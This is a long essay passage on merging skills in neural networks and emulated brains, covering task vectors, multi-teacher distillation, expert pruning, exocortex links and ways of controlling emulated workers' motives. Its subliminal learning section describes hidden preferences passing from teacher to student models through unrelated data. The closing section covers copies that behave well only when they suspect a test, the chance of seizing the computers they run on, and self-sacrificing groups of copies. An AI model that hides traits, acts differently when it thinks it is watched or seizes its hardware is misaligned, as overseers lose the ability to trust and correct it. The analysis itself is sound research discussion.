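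Suppose an engineer makes two copies of the original two-unit network. One copy learns to output 1.2*x* when *x* is positive, by raising the first unit's outgoing weight from 1 to 1.2. The other learns to output 1.2*x* when *x* is negative, by changing the second unit's outgoing weight from −1 to −1.2. Averaging the two copies' weights gives a network that outputs 1.1*x* everywhere, so it has half of each skill. But if the engineer adds both changes to the original network, it outputs 1.2*x* everywhere and has both skills in full.

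Ilharco and colleagues call such a change a task vector. Engineers find it by the same subtraction that would show which synapses the lawyer's course of study had changed:

*τ* = *w*<sub>fine-tuned</sub> − *w*<sub>original</sub>

To combine several skills, engineers add the vectors to the original weights:

*w*<sub>new</sub> = *w*<sub>original</sub> + *λ*(*τ*<sub>1</sub> + *τ*<sub>2</sub> + …)

They choose the scale *λ* by trying several values on examples they have set aside.

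The team fine-tuned copies of an image model on eight tasks, such as identifying cars, traffic signs and satellite photographs. When they added two task vectors, the merged model averaged 98.9 per cent of the accuracy of the two specialists. With all eight vectors, their best model had 91.2 per cent. Subtracting a task's vector from the largest model cut average accuracy on that task from 64.8 to 19.0 per cent, while accuracy on a general image test fell only from 75.5 to 72.9 per cent. The team also trained a language model on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic output from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent. Random changes of the same size had little effect in either subtraction experiment.

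Adding task vectors seems to work because vectors for different tasks are nearly at right angles, so adding one hardly moves the network along another. Vectors for similar tasks, such as reading handwritten digits and reading house numbers, overlapped more. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) proposes a related explanation: if two fine-tuned models have a common ancestor, the internal activity of a model with both task vectors is roughly the sum of the activity in two models with one vector each.

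Ilharco and colleagues also found that large training steps harmed the merged model more than they harmed the specialists. A copy can therefore learn its own job well and still be hard to merge.

### When specialists interfere

In the small network, the two skills used different weights. If one skill had needed a weight to rise by 0.2 and the other had needed it to fall by 0.2, the changes would have cancelled out and the merged network would have learned neither skill. Such conflicts become more likely as the number of tasks grows. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a "see-saw effect", in which improving a merged model in one subject makes it worse in another. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) still treats matching the separate specialists as an ideal that task arithmetic has not reached.

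Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, ran a test close to the situation Hanson describes. They started from one model with 35 billion parameters and trained six specialists from it, each in a different subject, including general reasoning, following instructions and using software tools for business tasks. The training was heavy enough to take the specialists a long way from their common ancestor. The team then tried to get all six specialisms back into a single model of the same size, and measured the share of the specialists' improvement that it kept:

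recovery = (merged model − ancestor) / (specialists − ancestor)

Each term is an average score over the six subjects. Weight averaging recovered 24.1 per cent, task arithmetic 37.1 per cent, and TIES, the best merging method, 42.3 per cent. TIES keeps only the largest fifth of each specialist's changes and resolves conflicts where specialists changed a weight in opposite directions.

These figures are far lower than the 91.2 per cent in the 2022 experiment because that experiment compared whole scores. By that measure, the averaged model would get about 96 per cent, since the ancestor was already nearly as good as the specialists. Recovery is more relevant to the owner, because the lawyer could already do a lot of legal work before she specialised, and the owner paid for the improvement. In general reasoning and business tool use, the averaged model did slightly worse than the ancestor, so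 merging lost the entire benefit of the training in those subjects.

Some skills merge much more easily than others. Averaging recovered 74 per cent of the improvement in business understanding. When Liang and colleagues gradually moved the ancestor's weights towards those of the business specialist, most of the improvement came early. The improvement in reasoning and tool use appeared only when the weights had moved almost all the way, and an average of seven models never gets that close to any one of them.

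Another experiment gave a better result. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) merged five specialists in tasks that involve images, such as reading documents and operating software through its screen. Before any further training, the merged model had recovered 74 per cent of the improvement. Chang and colleagues cite one study of text models in which merging recovered less than half, and another in which it recovered most.

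Liang and colleagues attribute such differences to how far the specialists have drifted from their starting point. Much of the earlier research used specialists trained by reinforcement learning in a single subject. This training tends to keep a model close to where it started, as Shenfeld's team also found. Earlier training may also matter. Two of the five specialists in Chang's experiment had trained in several subjects before they specialised, which probably made them easier to combine.

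### Specialists as teachers

Engineers can also combine specialists by distillation, which means training one network to reproduce the outputs of another. Nobody has to find out where the specialist keeps its skill. The version that now dominates is multi-teacher on-policy distillation, where "on-policy" means that the student practises on its own answers. For a patent model and a tax model, it would work like this:

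1. The student model receives a question about patents and writes its own answer.
2. The patent model reads that answer and, at every point in it, gives the probability of each possible next word.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights so that its own probabilities move closer to those.
4. When the question is about tax, the tax model does the marking instead.

The usual measure of the remaining difference is the KL divergence, which Shenfeld's team used to predict forgetting.

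Training the student on example answers written by the specialists would be simpler, but *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a student that has only seen good answers isn't trained to handle the situations its own mistakes lead to, and these mistakes compound in a long answer. A law student who reads excellent contracts but never has her own drafts corrected has the same problem.

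In 2025, Cohere averaged the weights of separately trained experts to make Command A, while DeepSeek had specialists write training data for DeepSeek-V3.2. By 2026 many developers had moved to on-policy distillation. The Solar Open 2 team used it to combine twelve specialists, and the KAT-Coder-V2.5 team used it to combine five. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model made from seven specialists. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one made from two, an expert in reasoning and independent tasks and an expert in helpfulness, safety and conversation. Liang and colleagues list DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3, MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron 3 Ultra as further examples.

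With Liang's six specialists, the details of the method made an enormous difference:

| Method | Share of the specialists' improvement recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| Training on the specialists' correct answers | 10.7 |
| Basic on-policy distillation | 30.0 |
| Best earlier form of on-policy distillation | 79.8 |
| Liang and colleagues' method, first stage | 91.3 |
| Liang and colleagues' method, both stages | 97.0 |

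Their method begins by averaging the ancestor and all six specialists. The average performs poorly as a final model, but it is a good student because its likely next words overlap more with each specialist's than the ancestor's do, which makes the specialists' corrections easier to use. Starting from the ancestor instead reduced recovery in the first stage from 91.3 to 71.4 per cent. The student then trains mainly on questions that a specialist can answer and the ancestor cannot, and every specialist counts equally. A frozen copy of the averaged model serves as an additional teacher to keep the student from losing existing knowledge. Without it, recovery fell to 60.8 per cent.

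General reasoning still lagged after the first stage, so the team averaged the student with the reasoning specialist and ran a short second round of distillation. Reasoning rose from 96.9 to 99.6 per cent of the specialist's score, while two other subjects lost about a point each. The final model reached at least 98.9 per cent of the specialist's score in every subject and beat the specialist in visual perception. The tests in four of the six subjects are private, so outsiders can't check those results. But the method also recovered 97.5 per cent in a second experiment that used five specialists and public models and data.

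Chang's team got a similar result with a simpler method. After merging their five specialists, they ran 50 rounds of on-policy distillation with equal numbers of questions from each subject:

| Subject | Best specialist | Merged | Merged, then distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 72.9 | 67.5 | 71.0 |
| General questions about images | 66.4 | 62.3 | 64.9 |
| Documents and charts | 79.6 | 77.0 | 77.8 |
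| Operating software | 79.7 | 77.0 | 78.3 |
| Understanding physical surroundings | 56.0 | 54.3 | 57.1 |
| Average | 70.9 | 67.6 | 69.8 |

The final model beat one specialist and was between 1.4 and 1.9 points behind the other four. A model trained on all five subjects together averaged 65.9 and scored below the specialist in every subject. In this case, training specialists separately and then combining them worked better than training a generalist from the beginning.

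At least for networks, these results count against Hanson's expectation that a generalist may be much worse than each specialist. One model can apparently hold five or six specialisms with little loss. He is still right that specialists usually keep an advantage, and even a 1 per cent difference would matter to an owner with thousands of copies. The owner would probably keep specialists for common jobs and use the merged lawyer for work that needs both subjects, such as the tax treatment of patent licences.

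Distillation would be harder to apply to the lawyer than to a language model, which outputs a probability for every possible next word. To get the equivalent from the lawyer, the owner could start many copies of her from one saved state, show each the student's unfinished draft, and count how often each next word appears. Adjusting the student's synapses to match would require gradients through a working brain. Without gradients, the lawyer would have to tutor the student by explaining her corrections. The black-box assumption allows tutoring, but it may not save much time. Liang's student practised on at least 42,000 questions in the first stage. If tutoring required as many, at half an hour each and 12 hours a day, it would take the lawyer nearly five subjective years. There is no strong reason to expect the same number, because people can learn a rule from one explanation and networks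 usually need many examples.

### Traits that pass along with the skill

A specialist may also teach a student things that nobody meant it to teach. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. An experimenter tells a language model that it loves cats, for example, then has it continue lists of random numbers. The experimenter discards any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tunes a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy often says "cat", although it has never seen the instruction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that a student that has learned to love owls this way also mentions them when answering everyday questions.

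Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the models' common origin. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose both models start from weights *w*, the teacher's preference has moved it to *w* + *d*, and a little training on the teacher's numbers moves the student to *w* + *s*. The squared distance between student and teacher changes by

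|*s*|² − 2*s*·*d*

If *s* points even partly in the same direction as *d*, the second term is larger than the first for a small enough step, and the student moves closer to the teacher. Because the student moves through the same space of weights as the teacher did, learning to produce the teacher's numbers can also bring it closer to the teacher's preference.

A common origin strengthens the effect but is not necessary for it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small student models on number lists generated by teacher models with a favourite animal. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 per cent of students became more likely to name the teacher's animal than any student in a control group, and among these the median increase in probability was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting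 weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19 per cent of students met the same threshold, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

Tang and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation, in which the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied probabilities for each next word. They removed every text that mentioned the teacher's favourite animal. The preference still passed to the student, and models with a common origin no longer had a consistent advantage. This is partly because the teacher gives the animal a slightly higher probability even where the word never appears. When the team left the names of animals out of the calculation, the effect shrank sharply, but it did not disappear between copies of the same model.

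Nief's team consider the effect fragile. Their student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as the training, but in only 12.9 per cent without it, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. Tang and colleagues found the effect when training all the weights, but in a much smaller model, so both results may be correct.

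The owner therefore has reason to check more than the student's knowledge of tax. If the tax lawyer has become cynical about her clients during her five years, she could pass this on through her corrections, even if she never mentions clients. Human teachers already influence their students' attitudes, and nobody knows whether brains with a common origin would also have a hidden channel like the one in networks. As with forgetting, the owner could compare the student's answers with those of her saved earlier self, this time on many subjects unrelated to tax.

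### Merging two copies of one brain

Two copies of the lawyer would start with an advantage over most networks, because every neuron in one has an exact counterpart in the other. This avoids the problem of swapped units, which would arise between the brains of two different people. The owner also has the saved state from which both copies began, and could use it to calculate a task vector for patents and another for tax, and add them.

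But the correspondence between the copies would get worse with time, because a brain changes its connections as well as their strengths. In the mice Hayashi-Takagi's team studied, learning to balance on a rotating rod remodeled many spines in the motor cortex. Five years of different work would presumably change far more. If the patent lawyer has grown a synapse between two neurons and the tax lawyer has not, averaging gives the merged lawyer a synapse half as strong. Adding the changes gives her the whole synapse, but the neurons it connects may have taken on other roles while the tax lawyer was learning.

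The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Mind uploading and continuity* argues that a memory consists of changes relative to the state of the network at the time, so the same change may mean something different in two copies that have had different experiences. The post offers no experiments, but its argument fits results from artificial neural networks, where merging works best for specialized models that have stayed close to the model they were copied from.

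Neurons also have firing thresholds, which can make two harmless changes harmful together. In the fly model by Shiu and colleagues, a neuron fires when a steady input raises it more than 7 millivolts above its resting level. Suppose that when the patent lawyer sees a certain word, the synapses she strengthened raise one of her neurons by 4 millivolts, and that in the tax lawyer, different synapses raise the same neuron by 4 millivolts. The neuron stays silent in both, but in the merged lawyer it rises by 8 millivolts and fires, and it might set off others that neither specialist would have activated. A real brain has ways to rebalance itself, so the merged lawyer might eventually recover, but it is hard to say which of her memories would survive.

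A common origin could even cause some conflicts. Two copies that start from the same state probably tend to use the same neurons to store their next experiences, because those neurons were the most ready to change. The patent lawyer's memory of her first morning and the tax lawyer's memory of hers might then occupy many of the same synapses. This is a guess, but an experimenter with access to both emulations could easily check it.

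Even if both sets of memories survived intact, they would contradict each other. The merged lawyer would remember spending the same Tuesday in two different offices. She might remember trusting a colleague and also having fallen out with him. She could probably cope with some of this if she knew she had once been two people. It would matter more if one copy had learned the old patent deadline and the other the new one, because adding the changes would not settle which she should believe. Distillation avoids most of this problem, because the student learns how to do the work without acquiring anybody's memories of doing it.

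If closeness is what matters, the owner might do better to merge copies every evening than once after five years. Suppose 1,000 short-lived copies of the lawyer each review a different contract and the owner averages them. Averaging shrinks a change that occurred in only one copy, such as the memory of a particular contract, to a thousandth of its size, but preserves a change that occurred in all of them, such as getting used to a new kind of clause. The permanent lawyer would wake up with a little of her copies' shared experience and almost none of their separate memories, which is roughly what an owner would want. But a day's changes might be too weak to notice, or the copies might have learned the same lesson through different synapses, in which case averaging would erase the lesson too. The owner could try repeatedly from the same saved states, although some attempts could produce a confused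 or distressed person.

SelfAwarePatterns suggests another way to share experience, without directly editing synapses. The owner could record everything one copy sees, hears and feels, and play it back to the other, who would form her own memories of the events in whatever way her brain now stores them. She might find it strange to experience the results of actions she had not decided to take. Living through the tax lawyer's five years would also take her five subjective years, during which she could have studied tax herself.

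## Removing parts of a mind and joining different minds

An owner who only needs contracts reviewed might prefer an emulated lawyer with parts of her mind removed to a merged one, since simulating fewer neurons should cost less. In a later blog post, *General Evolvable Brains*, Hanson guesses that for many jobs an owner could remove 50 to 90 per cent of an emulation's brain modules before her performance suffered too much.

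### How much of a brain one job needs

Hanson notes that single-celled organisms make many more enzymes than they need in any one environment. Making the surplus takes resources, but it helps evolution find new ways of living. He also describes a circuit with four inputs and four outputs. Four logic gates would be enough for it, but random changes lead to new designs much more easily when there are sixteen. The human brain may have evolved similarly, as a very large set of mental tools that can connect in many combinations. That would explain why people use less of the brain as they get better at a task, and why they often recover from brain injuries.

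A circuit with sixteen gates may use all of them, even if a different design could do the same job with four. Deleting parts works only if those parts are idle. If the lawyer's brain spreads its work over all its parts, the owner would have to redesign it, which is impossible under the black-box assumption.

If trimming works, the savings are large. Suppose the cost of running the lawyer is proportional to how much of her brain the computer simulates. For 10,000 copies who each work for 20 years, removing half of her brain would save the equivalent of 100,000 subjective years of running time. By comparison, inserting patent law into the generalist instantly and at no cost would save five subjective years.

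The owner could find removable parts by trial and error, dividing the brain into, say, 1,000 pieces and testing the removal of each one on copies who review contracts. With 157 pairs of copies working for a day in each test, as in the earlier example, the search would take about 860 subjective years. But small losses could add up unnoticed. Five hundred removals that each reduced the lawyer's output by 0.2 per cent would together reduce it by 63 per cent. The owner should therefore compare each new version with the original lawyer as well as with the previous version.

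Hanson's suggestion loosens his own black-box assumption. He had ruled out extracting a single ability from an emulation, but an emulation who has lost nine-tenths of her modules and still reviews contracts well comes close to that. She is still a black box in that the owner doesn't need to know how her remaining parts work. But the method requires a brain whose parts the owner can remove separately, and Hanson had told Smigrodzki that nobody knew brains to be more modular than ordinary software.

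One reader of the post objected that productive emulations might lack the modules people use to compete for status or enjoy stories, and that Hanson could then no longer assume they behave like ordinary humans. Another replied that Hanson meant spare capacity, which an owner could remove without changing anybody's behaviour. But the owner's tests wouldn't distinguish spare capacity from those modules. If an emulated lawyer is tested only on contracts, her love of music and her affection for her children will also look like spare capacity.

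### What H.M. lost and kept

Henry Molaison, whom researchers call H.M., was an adult in 1953 when the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner part of both his temporal lobes to treat severe epilepsy. According to *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I*, the operation destroyed nearly all of the amygdala and part of the hippocampal region but left the outer cortex almost untouched.

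Afterwards H.M. could hold information for about 30 seconds but could not form lasting memories, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*. His personality and general knowledge survived. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* adds that he had lost some older memories, including the death of a favourite uncle three years earlier. His IQ was 116 at age 44, so an intelligence test alone would not have shown an owner that anything was wrong.

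A copy who works for only an hour before retiring may still need the hippocampal region to remember new information for more than 30 seconds. A lawyer, for example, can't review a contract if she forgets clause 3 before she reaches clause 40, even if all her legal knowledge is stored elsewhere.

H.M. could still learn some skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he didn't remember doing it before. This helped persuade psychologists that skills are separate from knowledge of facts. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* disputes that conclusion, because H.M. heard the instructions again each time and used them while he drew. His case shows that a person can acquire a skill without remembering the practice, but not that an owner could keep a skill and remove the knowledge that goes with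 it. Drafting a patent claim also takes far more knowledge than tracing a star.

### Living with one hemisphere

In his post, Hanson also mentions people who have lost half of their brain without losing much of their ability. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) scanned six adults who had lost one hemisphere to epilepsy surgery in childhood. While the participants rested, the team measured which regions became more and less active together. Such regions form networks, for example for vision, movement or attention. *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults* compares the six with healthy people scanned on the same machine and with a sample of 1,482 others. The remaining hemisphere had the usual networks, and these communicated with one another more than in healthy people.

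This doesn't show that an owner could trim an adult mind in the same way. Surgeons remove a hemisphere because it is already diseased. Lynn Paul, one of Kliemann's co-authors, says in The Scientist's *Missing Brain Hemisphere Tied to Fortified Neural Networks* that the other hemisphere has to take on extra work even before the operation. Children's brains are also more adaptable. Damage to the area for colour vision can leave an adult permanently unable to see colours, but *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) says that the same damage in early childhood most likely would not. The lawyer would be a scan of a healthy adult whose hemispheres have divided the work between them for decades. Kliemann warns in Medical Xpress' *Brain scans reveal how the human brain compensates* (2019) that even a very small injury can have devastating effects.

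The scans are also weak evidence about what a hemisphere can do. In some operations, surgeons leave the diseased hemisphere in place but cut its connections. *Intrinsic resting state functional connectivity in the isolated and connected hemisphere* reports that the isolated hemisphere keeps its networks, and that communication between them is stronger there than in the working hemisphere. So normal-looking networks don't prove that a hemisphere is contributing to anybody's thinking, or stronger communication that it has taken over lost functions.

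Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe a case more relevant to the lawyer, that of a man who lost nearly all of his right hemisphere to a stroke at 39. He kept his language, and after three years he went back to part-time work as a graphic designer. He had lost the left half of his field of vision and had lasting weakness on his left side. Six years after the stroke, most of his test scores were in the low normal range, though he scored 8 out of 20 on a test of recognising incomplete pictures, compared with an average of 13. Fisher and colleagues call his recovery remarkable and don't know whether it is typical. Most people depend more on the left hemisphere for language, so a lawyer who lost that one might do much worse.

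If computing is the only expense, a lawyer with half a brain who does half as much work costs the same per contract as one with a whole brain, so a recovery like this man's might only break even. The owner might get a better recovery than a stroke patient's, though. Sotala and Valpola cite evidence that adult cortex can adapt surprisingly well to slow changes, so the owner could remove tissue a little at a time. The owner could also try this on many copies and keep the one who recovered best. Three years of recovery would add almost nothing to the cost of 10,000 workers, but the copies who weren't kept would also have suffered a severe brain injury.

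### Removing experts from language models

Engineers already trim language models to fit particular jobs. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has a pool of alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them, for example 8 out of 128. All the experts take up memory, so an engineer who needs the model for only one purpose can delete some of them.

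To choose which ones, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, run sample texts through the model and give each expert *j* a score:

*S*<sub>*j*</sub> = average of *g*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*) × ‖*f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*)‖ over the tokens *x* sent to expert *j*

Here ‖*f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*)‖ is the size of the expert's output and *g*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*) is the weight the router gives it. An expert that the router rarely uses can still score highly if its contribution is large when it is used. The team then deletes the lowest-scoring quarter or half of the experts in every layer, without further training.

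The choice of sample texts largely determines which abilities survive pruning. When the team used samples that included programming to remove half the experts from two very large models, accuracy on programming problems fell by only 1.2 per cent on average. When the team used general web text to prune models, programming ability collapsed, in some cases to zero.

Later experiments looked more closely at how pruning damages other abilities. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) pruned a model mainly for programming and measured its perplexity on ordinary conversation, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well. *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) used English samples to decide what to prune, then tested the pruned models in English and Lithuanian.

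| Experiment | Experts removed | Ability the engineers wanted to keep | Another ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasby and colleagues, Qwen3-30B | 50% | Programming: 55.8% before, 54.1% after | Multiple-choice questions: 72.1% before, 50.3% after |
| Jha, Qwen3.6-35B | 50% | Two programming tests: 89.0% and 77.2% before, 89.6% and 72.8% after | Perplexity on conversation: 5.2 before, 12.0 after |
| Jha, Qwen3.6-35B | 75% | The same two tests: 78.7% and 65.9% after | Perplexity on conversation: 30.9 after |
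| Rasymas and Kvedaras, Qwen3-30B | 25% | English reading questions: 94.3% before, 93.3% after | Lithuanian reading questions: 89.9% before, 22.3% after |

After pruning, the last model did no better in Lithuanian than random guessing among four answers, and tests in English would not have revealed this. The experts the team kept using English samples were 90 to 94 per cent the same as those it kept using Lithuanian samples, so the damage came from losing a small number of them. Other languages may be safer. In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026), models pruned for translation still handled Russian, Mandarin and Spanish, although the samples contained none of them. The lawyer could lose abilities in the same way the model lost Lithuanian. Noticing that a client is lying, for instance, might depend on a few parts of her brain that she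 hardly uses for routine contracts.

Keeping only the parts of an emulation that matter more for contracts than for anything else might remove parts it needs for every task. Jha tested the equivalent by ranking experts by how much more they mattered for programming than for conversation. This worked worse than ranking them by their importance for programming alone, because a model also needs the experts that every task uses. Jha also found that the best rule depends on the model. Lasby's rule was best on Qwen3.6, but on Gemma 4, a rule based on how heavily the router used each expert beat it by 12.8 points. A method that safely trims one person's emulation might therefore damage another's.

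A pruned model can also keep its knowledge but lose the habits that make it useful. *Prune, Don't Merge* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) tested pruned models on five tasks from a web-hosting company. Qwen3-30B with half its experts removed kept 99.1 per cent of its average score on tasks with short, fixed answers, but only 70.3 per cent on writing tasks. When models got significantly worse at designing marketing emails, at least about nine-tenths of the loss came from failures such as invalid files, layouts that broke on phones, and text that never stopped.

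Mixture-of-experts models should be easier to trim than a brain, because their designers built them out of separate blocks, called experts, and the router shows which ones each task uses. But the blocks don't correspond neatly to abilities. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that specialisation lies in particular neurons within and across experts. Keeping the most important three-quarters of these neurons preserved 90 to 98 per cent of performance on average, depending on the model and the version of the method. Keeping half preserved 44 to 88 per cent. These results give some support to the lower end of Hanson's range, for narrow jobs, but little to the idea of removing 90 per cent.

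Deleting experts also saves memory without saving much computing, since the router still sends each token to the same number of experts. Similarly, trimming the lawyer would save much computing only if her idle neurons took nearly as much computing to simulate as her busy ones.

### Linking two brains through an artificial cortex

Sotala and Valpola were mainly interested in joining minds. They propose an exocortex, an artificial extension of the cortex, which would work roughly like this:

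1. Engineers connect one person's brain to an exocortex. They would probably need millions of connections.
2. The brain and the exocortex learn what each other's signals mean. This takes at least days, and more likely months or years.
3. The exocortex gradually takes over some of the brain's work, and perhaps all of the cortex's work as the brain ages.
4. Two people connect their exocortices, and each can begin to use what the other knows.

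The second step relies on a theory of attention called biased competition. Each area of the cortex mainly represents its own input, such as part of what the eyes see. When that input is ambiguous, signals from other areas bias it toward one interpretation, so the areas tend to settle on the same object. An exocortex that followed this rule and had enough connections could bias the brain in the same way, and the brain could bias the exocortex. The second step is slow because each area has to learn from experience what the other areas' signals predict.

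Sotala and Valpola make three assumptions about the cortex:

- Most of it runs variations of one algorithm, so engineers wouldn't have to reproduce hundreds of different ones.
- Neuroscientists already understand fairly well how it processes information and how attention arises.
- Its algorithm can move information from one area to another, so memories could migrate into the exocortex.

For the first assumption, they cite adults who learned to see through a display that stimulates the tongue. Like Smigrodzki's similar claim, this would help engineers build a blank cortex but not locate the lawyer's knowledge of patent law. The second assumption may be reasonable for attention. Biased competition could explain why she notices a clause in a contract, but not how her brain represents a deadline. For the third, they cite long-term memories, which first form in the hippocampus and gradually become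 established in the cortex. H.M.'s loss of a memory that was three years old suggests that this process can take years. The process also occurs between brain areas that developed together, so it is weak evidence that memories would move into a device.

A reader of a draft also objected that the fibres between the two hemispheres may follow a particular pattern, and that without it engineers might need many more connections. The reader added that the cortex probably shifts its functions around by changing its wiring, and asked whether an exocortex could do the same. One author was unsure about both points but thought people could eventually solve such problems. The reader also wondered whether anything would stop two minds from merging completely and uncontrollably once a brain had learned to use the link. The author thought such a merger unlikely because a child's brain takes so long to mature.

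Existing implants support only a small part of the proposal. Sotala and Valpola describe cochlear implants that let many deaf people understand speech through 16 to 22 electrodes, and an array of 96 electrodes that let a person control a robotic hand. These devices show that people can learn to use artificial connections to their brains. But 200 to 250 million fibres join the brain's two hemispheres, and even an array with 100 times as many electrodes would have only one for every 20,000 fibres. The devices also carry only sounds and intended movements, not memories from one person to another.

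Emulations would remove the shortage of connections, because in software the owner can connect any neuron in one mind to any neuron in another. The owner could also cut the fibres between the hemispheres of a copy, let each half learn different things for a day or a year, and then reconnect them. This experiment, which nobody could ethically perform on a patient, would show how long two parts of one mind can be separated and still work together again.

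### Why strangers are harder to join than copies

Even with unlimited connections, the owner would need to know where to put them. The owner could connect each neuron in one copy of the lawyer to its match in another copy, but the lawyer's neurons have no such matches in an accountant scanned from a different person. The two brains don't contain the same number of neurons, so reordering the neurons, as engineers do with artificial networks, wouldn't produce an exact match. The owner could still connect corresponding regions.

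The two brains would also encode concepts differently. The lawyer's experiences determined which pattern of activity represents a patent in her brain. The nearest equivalent of that pattern in the accountant's brain might represent a smell or have no meaning.

Lasby and colleagues found a similar problem within single language models. Instead of deleting experts, engineers can group them and average each group into one. On programming, the averaging methods lowered accuracy by more than 5 per cent when the team cut the number of experts by a quarter and by more than 20 per cent when it cut the number by half, compared with 1.9 and 6.9 per cent for the team's own pruning method. The experts in a group belonged to the same layer, but their weights differed far more than a model's weights change during fine-tuning, and reordering their neurons didn't bring them close together. Experts were therefore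 hard to merge even though they had trained together in one network, and two strangers' brains have had no such shared training. The comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty of merging brains, though, because experts in one layer learn to do different things, while two people's visual areas do much the same work.

The owner could try to build a translator by playing thousands of sentences to both minds, recording their activity, and finding a formula that converts one mind's patterns into the other's. This should work best for ideas that both already have. If the lawyer has never learned what a deferred tax asset is, her brain has no pattern that corresponds to the accountant's, and she would have to learn the concept first. Sotala and Valpola's second step includes such learning.

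Sotala and Valpola also suggest a standard interface, which each person would learn once, like a language, and could then use with strangers. Directly linking every pair among emulations of 1,000 different people would require 499,500 translators, but with a standard interface, only the 1,000 emulations would have to learn it. Copies made after that would already know it. They expect such a link to convey images, tastes and whole episodes much faster than words can. A standard interface might still leave out whatever is peculiar to one mind, such as an expert's hunches.

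Even a successful link might not be worth making. The owner would have to run two brains, but Sotala and Valpola think joining them directly would probably produce a mind with only one focus of attention. If the owner later cut the link, each mind would lose access to what the other knew, so a temporary link wouldn't be a quick way to teach. An exocortex might support several trains of thought at once by combining the synaptic changes from each, but that could cause the same conflicts as adding up the changes in two copies.

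The main benefit they describe is noticing connections that neither mind would have thought to ask about. Their example is an economist joined to a physicist, who might discover that a phenomenon in one field resembles something in the other. Similarly, a joined lawyer and accountant might find a tax advantage in a patent licence. For routine work, the two could stay separate and talk to each other, which would take no more computing and would let them review two contracts at once.

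## Controlling minds whose motives cannot be read directly

Any of these ways of changing the lawyer's skills might also change what she wants. She could come back from five years of tax work willing to sell a client's secrets, or a software drug that makes her faster could also make her careless about harming people. Her saved state contains her motives, but the owner doesn't know how to find them. The owner can still influence her behaviour in several ways without reading or editing that state.

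### Choosing, testing and paying

The owner can begin by choosing carefully whom to scan. An ordinary employer has to judge the character of every new worker, but the owner has to judge only the one person scanned, because every copy starts with that person's motives. If the volunteers are at the peak of their careers, the owner could also examine decades of their past behavior.

The owner can then test copies. Shulman suggests exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. For example, a stranger might offer one copy of the lawyer a bribe for a client's file. If she refuses, the owner can start another copy from the same saved state and have the stranger offer more. The second copy doesn't remember the first offer, so she can't work out what the owner is looking for.

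As in the tests for rare side effects, 3,000 refusals in different staged situations would show that the lawyer probably gives in to fewer than one such temptation in 1,000. But if the owner then ran 73 million copies for one day each, and each copy met one real temptation, a rate just under one in 1,000 would still mean almost 73,000 betrayals. They might happen all at once, since a criminal who found an offer that worked on one copy could make it to the rest.

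An emulated lawyer who knows that her employer stages tests might behave well only because she suspects she is in one. This may be good enough if she can never tell a test from real work. But some situations, such as a chance to take over the computers she runs on, are hard to stage convincingly.

Short lives also help. A copy who ends or retires after a day has only that day to become cynical. And the owner can agree on terms with the original before making any copies, so that every copy remembers having agreed. In Hanson's version, the lawyer accepts that each copy will start with certain resources, and that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its computing.

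Finally, the owner can pay her, and clients can judge her by her reputation. A client cheated by one copy has good reason to distrust the others, so the honest copies would have a strong motive to report a dishonest one.

### Shulman's case for loyal groups

Shulman expects such methods to produce "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. The owner would test a saved state of an emulation until its loyalties are clear, make as many copies as the work requires, and replace each copy with a fresh one before its values can change. Any number of workers could then have the same stable motives and cooperate without laws to make them do so.

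This requires people who accept deletion. Shulman thinks some already would. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who believes this might regard deleting a copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death.

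Even a selfish person would have a reason to make her copies care about one another. If she is about to become two people and cares equally about both, making each care about the other best serves her wishes.

Competition would favour these groups. If wages fall to the cost of hardware, a group with slightly higher output can outbid everybody else for computers. A loyal group could also invest in improving its members' minds without fearing that a member would leave and sell copies of herself.

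In Shulman's more disturbing military example, a country could destroy its rival by attacking first, but the rival's retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attackers. Individuals who care about their own survival would never accept this. A superorganism might, because it can replace its dead from saved states. If the economy doubled every month, the superorganism would regain its former size in a little over three months.

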